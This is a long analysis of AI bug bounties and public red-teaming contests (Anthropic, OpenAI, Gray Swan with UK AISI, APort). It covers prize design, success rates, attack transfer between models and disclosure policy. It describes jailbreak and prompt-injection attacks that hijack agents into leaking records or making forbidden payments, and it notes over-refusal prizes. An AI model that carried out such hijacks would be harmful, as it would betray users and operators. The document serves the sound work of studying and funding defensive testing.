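Anthropic has published the most useful results. Before 2024, it ran an invitation-only bounty on its public models. In 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards. The 183 people who tested its prototype filters spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions. But the prototype refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical for a real product.

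The public demonstration in February 2025 used a version that refused far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic and HackerOne counted 339 participants, who spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

That comes to about $15 per hour worked by all participants. It is a cheap way to buy testing, but nearly 99% of the participants earned no prize money. Some probably spent a few minutes on the demonstration out of curiosity, while others may have worked for days and received nothing.

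A large public crowd found a universal jailbreak and a smaller selected group did not, but the safeguards, questions and prizes also differed, and chance could explain much of the gap. If people found universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would be a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours, so the two results are compatible even if the safeguards were equally strong.

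Along with the number of successes, a developer should publish how many hours testers spent and how much of that time came from experts. Three thousand hours without a universal jailbreak is much better evidence of strong safeguards than 30 hours would be.

OpenAI's bounties for biological risks are harder to learn from. In its July 2026 announcement, OpenAI didn't say how many people had taken part, how long they had worked or whether anyone had won the earlier $25,000 prize. It may have doubled the reward because too few able people were interested, or because it had received good findings and wanted more. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't use the increase as evidence about the right price.

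OpenAI's security bounty has a longer record. A day after OpenAI announced it in April 2023, contributors had found 14 vulnerabilities, according to Fortune (2023). The average payment was $1,287.50, but a single payment of $6,500 had raised it, and most rewards were between $200 and $300.

OpenAI's bug bounty programme had rewarded 209 submissions by late March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. That month, OpenAI raised the maximum reward for exceptional flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 and added temporary bonuses. A year later, the total had reached 409, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

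The programme therefore rewarded about 9 reports a month before the increase and 17 a month in the year after. The higher maximum may have helped, but OpenAI also had more products to test, and AI tools had made flaws easier to find. Unlike the Google study, OpenAI's figures have no comparison programme to separate these effects. They also can't be used to calculate an elasticity, because OpenAI raised the reward for exceptional flaws, which most contributors never find. The totals don't show whether the additional flaws were serious.

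### Small payments and uncertain decisions

Advertised maximums can give contributors a poor idea of what they will earn. Punto Informatico describes OpenAI's rewards before November 2026 as fairly low compared with its competitors' and cites a $5,000 award to Parameter Labs for a flaw that exposed private chats. The same article gives a flaw that exposes users' messages as an example of an exceptional finding, and the maximum for exceptional findings was already $100,000.

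The two flaws may have differed in severity. A flaw that exposes every user's messages is much worse than one that works only on a person who clicks a link. But a contributor who sees the $100,000 maximum cannot easily predict a $5,000 award. This uncertainty discourages professionals, who must decide whether a search is worth weeks of their time before they know what they will find.

Small rewards may also discourage people from testing AI agents. To earn the Safety Bug Bounty's $7,500 maximum, a contributor must find a severe problem, be able to reproduce it consistently, and recommend clear steps for dealing with it. Under the new security rewards, a critical software flaw can earn four times as much before bonuses. If the $7,500 limit still applies, someone who can choose between the two kinds of work will often earn more by looking for software flaws, even though a hijacked agent can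 also leak a user's private files.

The difference also means that it matters which programme handles a report, and OpenAI's teams can move reports between them. If a flaw in an agent could reasonably count as either a safety problem or a security vulnerability, the choice of programme might matter more to the contributor than any bonus for report quality. OpenAI could reduce this problem by paying the same amount for the same harm in both programmes.

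OpenAI's requirement that an attack on an agent work at least half the time excludes some serious flaws. An attack that succeeds 20% of the time would earn nothing, but an attacker who reached 1,000 users with it could expect to hijack about 200 agents. The rule does make reports easier to check. A reviewer who tries an attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once if it works half the time, but only a 23% chance if it works 5% of the time. A company that can run hundreds of automated trials has less need for such a high threshold, and could accept less reliable attacks and pay less for them.

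### Why most jailbreaks remain outside the public bounties

When OpenAI started its security bounty in 2023, it told people to report problems with a model's behaviour through a separate form. The company said such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. It also said investigating them required a lot of specialist research. In July 2024, the programme's rules on Bugcrowd still offered no money for reports of these problems.

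OpenAI now pays for more kinds of AI flaw, but it has kept much of this reasoning. In its public Safety Bug Bounty, it may make an exception for a flaw outside the usual categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. It excludes general ways around its content rules unless they demonstrably affect safety or abuse.

Reports are easier to judge when the problem has a specific fix, but a fix matters less when the aim is to learn whether safeguards work. The biological programme shows that OpenAI will pay for a jailbreak that may have no simple fix when the possible harm is serious enough. The company could do the same for other serious harms, without paying for every rude answer, if it could define success as clearly as it does for biology.

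Defining success is difficult. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks and said there was no agreed way to describe their severity. It also opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. A jailbreak that helps someone understand an old software flaw is clearly less serious than one that helps them break into a hospital, but many cases fall between the two. A company that published exact rewards for each level would have to defend many close decisions.

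Anthropic deals with this in its biological bounty by using an internal rubric and reserving the final decision for itself. It may have a good reason to keep part of the rubric private, because a full description of an excellent answer could show people what dangerous information to look for. But contributors then can't independently check whether Anthropic applied the rubric fairly. They also can't easily compare awards, because under the non-disclosure agreement they need Anthropic's permission to discuss their jailbreaks or identify other participants.

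Like disputes over severity, this uncertainty makes the prize worth less to contributors. Anthropic could publish the number and typical size of the rewards it has paid. That could make the offer more attractive without raising the prize or revealing how any jailbreak worked.

Requiring jailbreaks to be novel may also discourage people from reporting public ones. Anthropic says that one aim of the programme is to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public, but it promises money only for novel ones. Someone who reports a dangerous technique they saw on a forum may earn nothing if Anthropic already knows about it. Even if Anthropic doesn't, they can't be sure that a technique they didn't invent will count as novel. A small fixed payment for the first report of a public jailbreak would give people a reason to send it in, and would cost far less than the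 reward for discovering a new one.

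## Open red-teaming competitions

Almost anyone can enter a timed public contest, and its prizes and targets are fixed beforehand. Setting these in advance removes some of the uncertainty of a developer's own programme, where contributors often have to wait for a decision and can't predict the payment. In many contests, software scores each attack within seconds and a public leaderboard shows entrants how they rank.

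Contests also don't have to follow the first-report rule. In the largest agent contest of 2025, everyone who broke a target got credit for it, so the organiser could both collect attacks and measure how easily each model failed. But when the prize fund is fixed, each person's success leaves less money for the others.

### Five kinds of prize in one contest

Gray Swan ran that contest for a month in spring 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Entrants attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a customer database. They tried to make the agents break their rules in simulated settings, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. The contest had 44 tasks and 22 models, and Gray Swan hid the models' names. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost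 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* gives the rules for dividing the $171,800 fund. A "break" is a successful attack.

| Prize | Total | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Most breaks | $86,000 | The top 40 to 60 people in each of the first three waves, and the top 100 overall |
| Quantity | $45,000 | Everyone with a break, from three pools of $15,000 shared in proportion to breaks |
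| First breaks | $25,800 | The first person to break a given model on every task in a wave, $300 each time |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | The 20 people who found the most harmless requests that agents wrongly refused, $500 each |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | The first 50 new users to score a break, $100 each |

On the main leaderboards, a person could score only once for each combination of model and task, so entrants had to move on to harder targets to keep climbing. Gray Swan (2025) counted 110,089 attempts on the most robust model and 76,228 on the least robust, even though an attempt on the least robust model was more than four times as likely to succeed. Hard targets take more attempts, but people paid only for the number of successes might have avoided them.

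The quantity pools worked more like a small flat reward. In Gray Swan's example, $15,000 is split across 3,000 breaks, so each earns $5. But Gray Swan paid people only once their total winnings reached $100, and carried smaller sums over to later contests. At $5 a break, somebody with no other prize would need 20 breaks to be paid. A newcomer could reach $100 with a single break by winning one of the 50 newcomer prizes.

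The competition paid 161 people, about 8% of participants. The ten highest-ranked people together won about $53,700, or 31% of the fund. The top five each had exactly 924 breaks, which equals 44 tasks on 21 models. They had probably broken everything they could, since two models joined late. Gray Swan ranked these five by speed because they were tied. Their total winnings ranged from $3,659 to $9,262 because of other prizes, and the person who won the most was ranked fourth.

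Speed is an imperfect sign of skill. New waves opened on Saturdays at 1 p.m. New York time, which was 4 a.m. on Sunday in Melbourne, so prizes for the first break favoured people in convenient time zones.

Automatic judging kept triage costs low. Entrants could appeal a decision to a stronger AI model and then to a human reviewer at AISI. But some entrants passed the automatic judge without doing what the task intended. One task was to make an agent write in French, which its instructions forbade, and an entrant passed by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times. Zou and colleagues applied a stricter automatic judge before reusing any of the attacks.

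### Fifty people who did most of the work

Gray Swan's later contest covered only prompt injection, and an attack counted only if the agent's reply gave the user no sign of it. The organisers offered $40,000 over three weeks for attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 464 participants, 271,588 chats and 8,648 successful attacks. They don't explain how the organisers split the money, so the results can't be linked to a particular prize rule.

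Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their chats, and only one submission in eight passed. Having people review the submissions would have been expensive for a competition with a $40,000 prize fund, because they would have had to check about eight for every success.

The 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the chats, submissions and successes. They averaged about 150 successes each, compared with two or three for everyone else. Productive contributors to software bounties also outperform the rest, but by a smaller margin.

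Persistence may explain much of this gap. The top 50's share of successes was about the same as their share of attempts, and it should have been well above that if the gap were mainly due to skill. This test is rough because the 50 people with the most attempts may not be the 50 with the most successes, and skilled people may have chosen harder models. People who succeed early may also be more willing to continue.

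Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest. In software bounties, findings usually become rarer over time, but here a small variation on an old attack could count as a new success. The steady success rate therefore doesn't show that participants kept discovering new weaknesses.

### Ten equal prizes for new flaws

In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 on Kaggle, a data science competition website, for previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run. The prize fund was almost three times as large as that of Gray Swan's agent contest, but OpenAI split it into only ten prizes of $50,000 each.

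The rules, in Sculley, Marks and Howard (2025), *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, let each team submit up to five findings. Judges scored every finding from 0 to 10 on five scales:

- how severe the harm is
- how many people it could affect
- how new the flaw is
- how easily others can reproduce it
- how much the method teaches other red teamers

Judges also scored the clarity of the report and the quality of any code that teams supplied. Every team had to publish a write-up of its strategy, tools and lessons. Teams kept their findings in private datasets until the deadline, and timestamps determined who was first.

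These criteria reward spillovers more directly than those of the other contests, because a team scores higher on reproducibility and method if it explains its work well enough for others to use.

The novelty scale may have been a weak incentive, though. If the judges added the five scores, a complete duplicate would lose at most 10 of the 50 points. Under the multiplied bonus that Rehse and colleagues tested, a finding with zero novelty would earn nothing. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't made clear which flaws it already knew about, so a team could spend three weeks on one that OpenAI had seen before.

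OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by MCML, a German research centre whose member was on a top-20 team. With ten prizes for at least 600 entries, an average team could expect to win at most about $830, enough to pay one person for a week at roughly $20 an hour. Teams entered anyway, perhaps because they also wanted recognition from judges at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

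It also left the judges with a lot to read. If every team had submitted five findings, the seven judges would have had at least 3,000 to review in the planned 16-day judging period, or more than 400 each. The Gray Swan contests avoided this by defining success in advance, but a contest that asks for unknown flaws can't do that.

Fifteen teams later presented their work at an online workshop, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by a participant who writes as ndurner. At least one of their findings also applied to o4-mini, another OpenAI model. At the launch, Weedon had asked OpenAI to explain how it would act on the findings. Without such an explanation, outsiders can see which flaws won money but can't judge whether the $500,000 made later models safer.

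### A top prize that nobody claimed

A much smaller contest in 2026 offered larger prizes for harder levels. APort, a company that makes payment controls for AI agents, invited people to trick an agent at a simulated bank into paying someone it shouldn't. The first two levels were unpaid practice. Level 3 paid $500, level 4 paid $1,000 and level 5 paid $5,000. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports that nobody won the level 5 prize.

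At level 5, the agent had no permission to make payments, and a separate program checked every transfer before it went through. When Uchibeke replayed the attacks on 14 models without that program, money moved in 24% of level 5 trials, largely because the agent's instructions told it to attempt the payment. With the program in place, no money moved. Uchibeke acknowledges that this follows from the design, since the program permitted no payments at that level. A contributor could probably have won only by bypassing the program or finding a mistake in it.

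The unclaimed $5,000 prize is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent resists attack. It made up 77% of the $6,500 fund, but an organiser can afford to advertise a large reward when it is confident that nobody will earn it. Uchibeke, who founded APort, discloses the conflict of interest and released the data and analysis code so that others could check his results.

Level 5 offered five times the reward of level 4 but drew fewer attacks. After removing unusable entries, Uchibeke counted 1,293 attacks at level 4 and 853 at level 5. People may have thought level 5 was impossible or given up before they reached it.

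A long deadline didn't help much either. The contest stayed open from March to August, but 98% of the attacks arrived in the first week. Organisers who want more attempts might do better to add new targets than to leave the old ones open.

### Attacks that worked on other models

When one developer sponsors a contest, other developers may also benefit, because attacks found on one model can work on others. Zou and colleagues reran attacks from the 2025 contest and found that attacks that succeeded against robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. Models from the same developer were often vulnerable to the same attacks. In a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025), Zou said that 15–50% of attacks also worked on other models.

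Dziemian and colleagues measured this in more detail by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks from their contest. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. The attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A contest that pays the same for every success therefore underpays the most useful attacks. During the contest, it took about 200 attempts on average to beat Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. With equal pay, attackers would earn about 17 times as much per attempt on Gemini, although those attacks would help other developers less. The organiser could correct this by paying more for successful attacks on robust models, using success rates from an earlier wave to set the amounts without knowing anything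 about the contributors.

The difference in usefulness may be smaller than it appears from these figures. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and those scenarios may be easy on every model. Participants could also adapt a successful attack on one model before trying it on another, so the attacks the team reran may work unusually well on several models. Comparing attacks on different models within the same scenario would address the first problem.

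APort's attacks transferred to other models much less. When Uchibeke replayed the full conversations from the 2,809 attacks at levels 2 to 4, 73 attacks made at least one of the 14 models pay a forbidden recipient. None of the 73 worked on more than five models, and on average they worked on fewer than two. APort's participants had attacked a single live agent, while Gray Swan's could try their ideas on many models and keep those that worked. A developer therefore can't assume that every contest will produce attacks relevant to its own model.

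### What organisers released, and to whom

The contests' publication rules determine who can use this knowledge.

| Contest | Released to everyone | Released to selected organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, agents (2025) | Test scenarios, under the published plan, with the benchmark's leaderboard kept private | All attack data, to the AI companies that co-sponsored the contest |
| Gray Swan, prompt injection | Testing software and 95 attacks on one open-weight model | Each company's own results and those for open-weight models; everything to UK and US government institutes |
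| OpenAI on Kaggle | Write-ups, and findings once the deadline had passed | |
| APort | Nearly all attack transcripts and replay results | |

Participants in the 2025 agent contest had to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after it ended, a form of the delayed publication discussed earlier.

Companies received less of each other's data from the prompt injection contest than from the agent contest. For example, attacks on GPT-5 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Claude Opus 4.5, but other developers didn't receive them. Companies may have been more willing to take part because their competitors wouldn't see how their models had failed. The two government institutes hold the full data and could warn a developer whose model shares a weakness. None of the 95 public attacks worked on a closed model, which makes them relatively safe to release but of little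 use to the developers of closed models.

OpenAI and APort were more open, and they had less to protect. APort's bank was simulated. OpenAI can't fix the copies of gpt-oss-20b that people have already downloaded, so secrecy would mainly have kept the findings from the people using those copies. But at least one finding also worked on o4-mini, so publishing the findings could expose other models too.

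### Copying and repetition

Organisers found little direct evidence that people copied each other. Dziemian and colleagues removed repeated attacks on the same target before counting successes, but their method catches only word-for-word copies. They then found five groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios. Four groups came from one person each, and nine people contributed to the fifth. At APort, about 2% of attempts matched material that was publicly visible during the event.

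People reused their own work much more. One person submitted all 63 attacks in the largest of the five groups, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models. In the 2025 contest, one template worked on 58% of the tasks tested on one Google model. A person who used it on all 44 tasks could have scored about 25 points on that model with almost no new thinking.

The 2025 scoring rule therefore encouraged contributors to reuse an idea across targets. Breaking the same target a second time earned nothing on the main leaderboards, but using the same idea on a new target earned a full point. The quantity pools then paid for those successes again.

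Some repetition is useful, because if an attack works on nine models, all nine developers need to know, and that requires trying it on each model. But the organisers could do much of this by rerunning attacks automatically, as they did after both contests. Zou and colleagues say their transfer tests cost about $1,000 in computing.

The organisers' benchmark from the 2025 contest contains only 4,700 attacks, about 8% of the successful ones, because they took at most five for each combination of model and task. The rest still helped them estimate how often each model failed, but the organisers probably paid for more successes through the quantity prizes than they needed to find new weaknesses.

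An organiser could set aside part of the fund to reward distinct techniques. After the deadline, it could group nearly identical attacks, as Dziemian and colleagues did, and pay once for each group. Participants would know the rule in advance but wouldn't have to watch a novelty score while they worked. Watching such a score may have distracted people in the experiments by Rehse and colleagues. People would need to check the groups, because two attacks can look alike but exploit different weaknesses.

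### Whether extra prizes help newcomers

The smaller prizes in the 2025 contest let people outside the top ranks earn something, and far more people won money than in Anthropic's public demonstration. But neither of Gray Swan's papers reports newcomers' findings separately, so they can't show whether the $5,000 for first breaks paid for anything that experienced people would have missed.

In the prompt injection contest, the 414 less active participants produced about 1,000 successful attacks, but many may have been simple ones that the top 50 also found. An organiser could check this by counting the targets and techniques that only the less active group succeeded with.

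The best reason to attract beginners may be that some of them become experts. Kahn reports that the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told him that attacks on agents now take more technical skill, so fewer people are both able and willing to do them. The platform's community has stayed at about 15,000, but Fredrikson thinks it would have shrunk without a lot of work by the company.

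Gray Swan relaunched the platform in October 2026 with that problem in mind. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 contest, which had new scenarios each week until 2 November. Beginners can use easier challenges between contests and earn training certificates. The best performers can get invitations to paid testing, and vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements can attack models in private contests.

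This approach uses open contests to identify skilled people before offering them closer access, so newcomers don't need an employer or a track record elsewhere. But a high leaderboard rank may reflect free time as much as ability. Gray Swan could learn more about ability by looking at who beats the most robust models and how many attempts they need.

Gray Swan has also tried rewards that don't depend on the number of breaks. For the DEF CON 33 security conference, it offered four $250 prizes for the attacks that judges found most interesting. Its weekly practice challenges give points, skill labels and recognition for taking part regularly. These may keep people involved at little cost, but every successful break still earns the same number of points.

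### Comparing the contests

No organiser assigned prize rules at random, so differences between the contests can't show which rule works best. The agent and prompt injection contests differed in their models, tasks, dates and length as well as in their prizes. The 2025 contest combined five kinds of prize and let everyone compete for most of them at once, so nobody can tell which prize led a person to make another attempt.

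The prize fund came to about $86 per participant in both Gray Swan contests and about $85 in OpenAI's. This similarity is not good evidence for a pattern like the one the *Crowdsearch* model predicts, in which people join until the average reward falls to a fixed level. The tasks required very different amounts of work, and many people who joined OpenAI's contest never submitted an entry. Anthropic's demonstration paid about $162 per participant, which doesn't fit the pattern.

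Participants also chose whether to enter, which models to attack and when to stop. People who enjoy competition and can work without guaranteed pay are probably overrepresented. Specialists who charge by the hour may never enter, so even a very large contest can't show what they would have found.

Gray Swan could run a better test without much extra work. In the prompt injection contest, it showed each participant the models under different random names. It could also assign prize rules at random, for example by offering half of the participants extra money for beating robust models and the other half the same average amount for any success. Gray Swan would need to tell participants about the experiment when they signed up and give each group its own prize fund, so that one group's success didn't reduce the other's earnings.

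## What contributors and outside researchers say about pay and disclosure

Payout and contest records show what contributors did, but not why they did it or why others stayed away. In researchers' surveys and interviews, most contributors say they care about money, but many of their complaints are about things that a higher reward can't fix.

### What software contributors want

The most detailed rankings come from Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*. In 2019 they asked 56 people to list everything that affected their decisions about bounties. A largely separate group of 159 then rated the resulting 54 factors, and the researchers interviewed 24 people from the two surveys.

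The researchers converted the ratings into worth scores. If two factors have scores π₁ and π₂, the estimated chance that a contributor prefers the first is π₁/(π₁ + π₂). Among the benefits of bounties, money scored 0.191, learning 0.170 and reputation 0.048. A contributor would therefore put money above learning only 53% of the time, but above reputation 80% of the time. Scores for benefits can't be compared with scores for complaints, because the two were rated in separate lists.

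| What contributors want | How they rated it | What a reward schedule can change |
|---|---|---|
| Money | First of 10 benefits | The amounts, and how predictable they are |
| Learning | Second of 10 benefits | A little, by paying for write-ups that others can read |
| Reputation | Ninth of 10 benefits | How much a good record is worth in cash, through loyalty tiers |
| Legal safety | Fourth of 10 benefits | Nothing, since it takes a promise not to sue or a change in the law |
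| Fair treatment | Slow replies and disappointing decisions were the top two of 16 complaints | Some disputes over amounts, but not slow or careless reviewing |

Contributors look at different parts of a reward schedule. Three interviewees who specialised in severe flaws cared most about the top rewards. Three others looked at the low and medium rewards because they didn't expect to find anything critical. This fits the distinction between professional and incidental contributors that Google's researchers drew from payout records.

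When contributors chose a programme, its scope (the systems and kinds of flaw it covers) mattered more than the expected reward. Most interviewees preferred a wide scope because it gave them more chances to find something. A company can therefore make its programme more attractive without raising rewards by accepting more kinds of finding. A bounty that pays only for a universal jailbreak of a few fixed questions has a very narrow scope, which may put people off even if the prize is large.

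The low score for reputation may be misleading, because contributors could value reputation points mainly for the benefits they bring. Five interviewees said that a good reputation helped them get invitations to private programmes, and contributors rated those invitations fourth among 13 platform features.

Legal protection is also easy to underestimate. Only four of the first 56 people listed it as a benefit, yet 16 of the 24 interviewees thought it risky to work without a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. Six would not join a programme without one. AI testing adds a legal risk that no developer can waive. *FLARE-AI* notes that possessing evidence that a model can produce child sexual abuse material may be a crime.

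Companies that treat contributors poorly can lose reports without knowing it. Sixteen interviewees had disagreed with a company's evaluation of a flaw, and two said they might not report a potential flaw if they expected an argument about scope. Akgul and colleagues recommended that companies publish examples of past flaws with the amounts paid, and give frequent updates when they can't afford more reviewers. They also suggested that platforms consider insurance that pays contributors when a company rejects the result of mediation.

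These answers are weaker evidence about why people leave. The first survey asked about that separately, but the answers overlapped so much with general complaints that the researchers merged the two lists. The final ranking therefore shows what annoys contributors, which may not be what makes them quit. The researchers also recruited mainly active contributors, many of whom had at least one public report, so they probably missed people who had given up or never managed to start.

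A ranking also doesn't show how people would respond to a higher reward. Money ranked first here, yet HackerOne's records showed a low elasticity. Both can be true if people insist on being paid but don't search harder for a larger reward. To measure the response, a company would have to vary its offers and record what people do.

### Why people attack AI models

AI red teamers put more weight on curiosity, at least in the early days. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, a few months before OpenAI opened its security bounty. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and many also worried about the harm AI might do. Some already did this work professionally, one hoped to be hired for it, and many valued the attention their posts attracted.

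The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions, so their sample favours those who enjoy sharing. The sample also predates large prizes, which may have attracted people with other motives. The interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) show a wider mix of motives. Some practitioners became interested through competitions, while others wanted to fill technical gaps or check models against European law.

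If people already attack models for fun, a reward may do more to encourage them to report their findings than to search. Most of the non-professionals Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and most kept no organised record of their prompts or the model's answers. A modest payment might persuade them to write up what they found.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and on earlier research by Anthropic. Anthropic found that some crowdworkers raised their earnings by reusing one template, such as a request for an insulting term, and changing a few words each time. A flat payment per completed task encourages this unless somebody checks whether each attack adds anything.

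The work can also be distressing. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes risks to red teamers' mental health and draws on similarly demanding occupations, where insecure contracts and limited healthcare benefits made it hard to protect workers. Bounty contributors usually have no employer to provide such protection, and those who find nothing take on these risks without pay.

### The case for secrecy

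A jailbreak report is a working attack, and waiting for a fix may not make it safe to publish, because a complete fix may not exist. Contributors quickly reuse published attacks. Four of the people Akgul and colleagues interviewed said that others could reproduce a disclosed flaw in different programmes, and one described everyone trying to earn a bounty with the same exploit. Criminals can reuse published attacks too. For biological weapons, the model's answers may be as dangerous as the prompt, and one misuse could do more harm than publication would ever prevent.

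Practitioners told Singh and colleagues that non-disclosure agreements also make developers more willing to let outsiders test models before they are finished, when problems may be easier to fix.

But a confidentiality agreement can also keep information from the developer. Singh and colleagues found that contracted red teamers often chose not to report safety issues to the company because they might want to discuss them publicly later and feared that doing so would break the agreement. A developer that demands secrecy about everything may therefore learn less than one that demands it only for dangerous details.

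### The case for publication

Publishing a weakness lets every developer whose system shares it respond. Otherwise, other developers depend on a warning from the developer that received the report, and *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Professional red teamers told Inie and colleagues that even they had built their tools from techniques that people posted on Twitter.

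Disclosure also helps contributors learn and gives them credit they can show an employer. Eighteen of Akgul and colleagues' 24 interviewees learned by reading disclosed reports, and ten used them to judge programmes, for example by seeing how a company had treated the person who reported a flaw. Outsiders can use the same information to check whether the company rejected valid findings or left serious ones unfixed. Rehse and colleagues warned in their 2024 policy brief that a developer that controls both the rewards and the reporting can choose a convenient test and publish only the flattering results.

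*AI Safety Bounties*, written by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2023, argues that confidential bounties could leave the public and policymakers with fewer examples of AI risks, even as the developer sees more. Many people would explore a model's failures without a bounty and post what they found, but a confidential bounty pays them not to publish.

Competition for contributors is unlikely to make companies more open. Akgul and colleagues' respondents rated the ability to view disclosed flaws as the third most useful platform feature, but they placed disclosure policy near the bottom of their reasons for choosing a programme. A company that publishes no reports can therefore benefit from contributors who learned from other companies' reports, and lose few contributors by doing so. If every company does the same, contributors have much less to learn from.

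Giving different people different information would resolve much of the dispute. Other developers need the working prompt, but the public doesn't. Outsiders can check many of a company's decisions from the number of reports, the reasons for rejecting them and the time it took to respond. The hardest conflict is over helping contributors learn, because a description detailed enough to teach a new technique may also be detailed enough to misuse.

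### Sending one report to several developers

The paper *FLARE-AI* presents an open-source reporting system of the same name, which lets a contributor tell several affected organisations about a flaw without publishing it. Its designers compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. The forms range from 7 to 53 fields, so somebody who finds a jailbreak that works on several models may have to describe it several times in different ways.

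The new form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third sends people to the proper authorities instead of letting them submit illegal evidence. The other answers determine which questions come next. The form has six required fields but allows up to 30, because developers need details such as the model's version and whether the person used a website, an API or another company's product.

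*FLARE-AI* lets contributors download the finished report and choose which AI developers, security agencies and incident databases to send it to, if any. If the report names a model, the system suggests recipients. The report is in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. The system doesn't store reports centrally, because a collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers.

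Contributors control who receives a report and can stay anonymous, but assigning credit for a shared report is harder than sharing it. If five developers receive the same jailbreak, each applies its own bounty rules, so one may pay while the others reject it as out of scope. A dated copy of the report could help prove who found the jailbreak first. The developers could also contribute to a joint reward, which would pay the finder for some of the benefit that competitors now get without paying. Someone who found the flaw under a bounty's non-disclosure agreement might need the company's permission to warn anyone else.

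The designers watched security researchers report real flaws using early versions of the form, and changed it in response. Later research would have to show whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### Who should pay and who should judge

Even with a shared form, each developer still judges the flaws in its own product and decides what they are worth. Researchers have proposed taking some or all of that power away from developers.

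| Design | Who defines success | Who judges | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run bounty | The developer | The developer or a panel it chooses | The developer |
| Third party with danger thresholds | An independent organisation or government | The third party | The third party |
| Separate roles | Rules for a particular use of the model | Independent validators | The developer, through an independent organiser |

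Developer-run programmes are the easiest to start, and the developer can give testers access that outsiders lack. Rethink Priorities suggested two versions: a panel-judged public contest with prizes of up to about $10,000 and an invitation-only programme with prizes of up to about $100,000. It preferred a third design, in which an independent body sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance and pays up to $1 million to anyone who shows that a public model crosses one. It estimated that a trial would cost up to $500,000.

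With a preset threshold, contributors know what they have to prove, and the developer can't save money by rejecting their evidence. But the threshold may miss dangers that nobody thought to define. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that red teamers who receive a list of harms tend to rely on it, even when they are free to look for other harms. The third party can't promise that the developer won't sue, so contributors would still want the developer's consent. Proof of a dangerous capability may also be dangerous itself. Rethink Priorities was unsure whether bounties would remain worthwhile as AI advanced, and recommended reviewing their safety every year.

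Rehse and colleagues wanted red teaming to measure how hard it is to make a model misbehave in a particular use, such as giving medical advice. In their brief, red teamers attack the model, validators judge the results, an organiser recruits both groups, and the developer supplies the model and pays for the testing. Red teamers earn more for harmful and novel findings. The developer pays more if its model fails often, which gives it a reason to test thoroughly beforehand.

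They proposed measuring difficulty by the money spent or the red teamers' skill, which is a problem when that skill is unknown. Suppose it takes 200 hours on average to break one model and 50 to break another. The first may be more robust, or more skilled people may have tested the second. The organiser could avoid this by having the same people test both models in random order. It could then tell which model was harder for that group to break without measuring anyone's skill.

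The brief compares this arrangement to financial audits, which companies also pay for. But a developer that can choose its organiser may choose a lenient one. One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees suggested paying red teamers with public and philanthropic money instead. That would remove the conflict of interest, but also the developer's financial incentive to test beforehand. Charging developers a compulsory fee that rose with the number of failures would keep that incentive, if someone other than the developer chose the organiser.

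Developers have tried versions of both developer-run designs. In 2022, OpenAI received 1,500 entries to a contest for feedback on ChatGPT and gave 20 winners $500 each in API credits. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that OpenAI's researchers had learned nothing valuable from the entries, and blamed mistakes in the contest's design. The researcher would have asked each entrant for several examples of one problem, to show whether the problem was more than an isolated bad answer. The later biological bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the invitation-only version.

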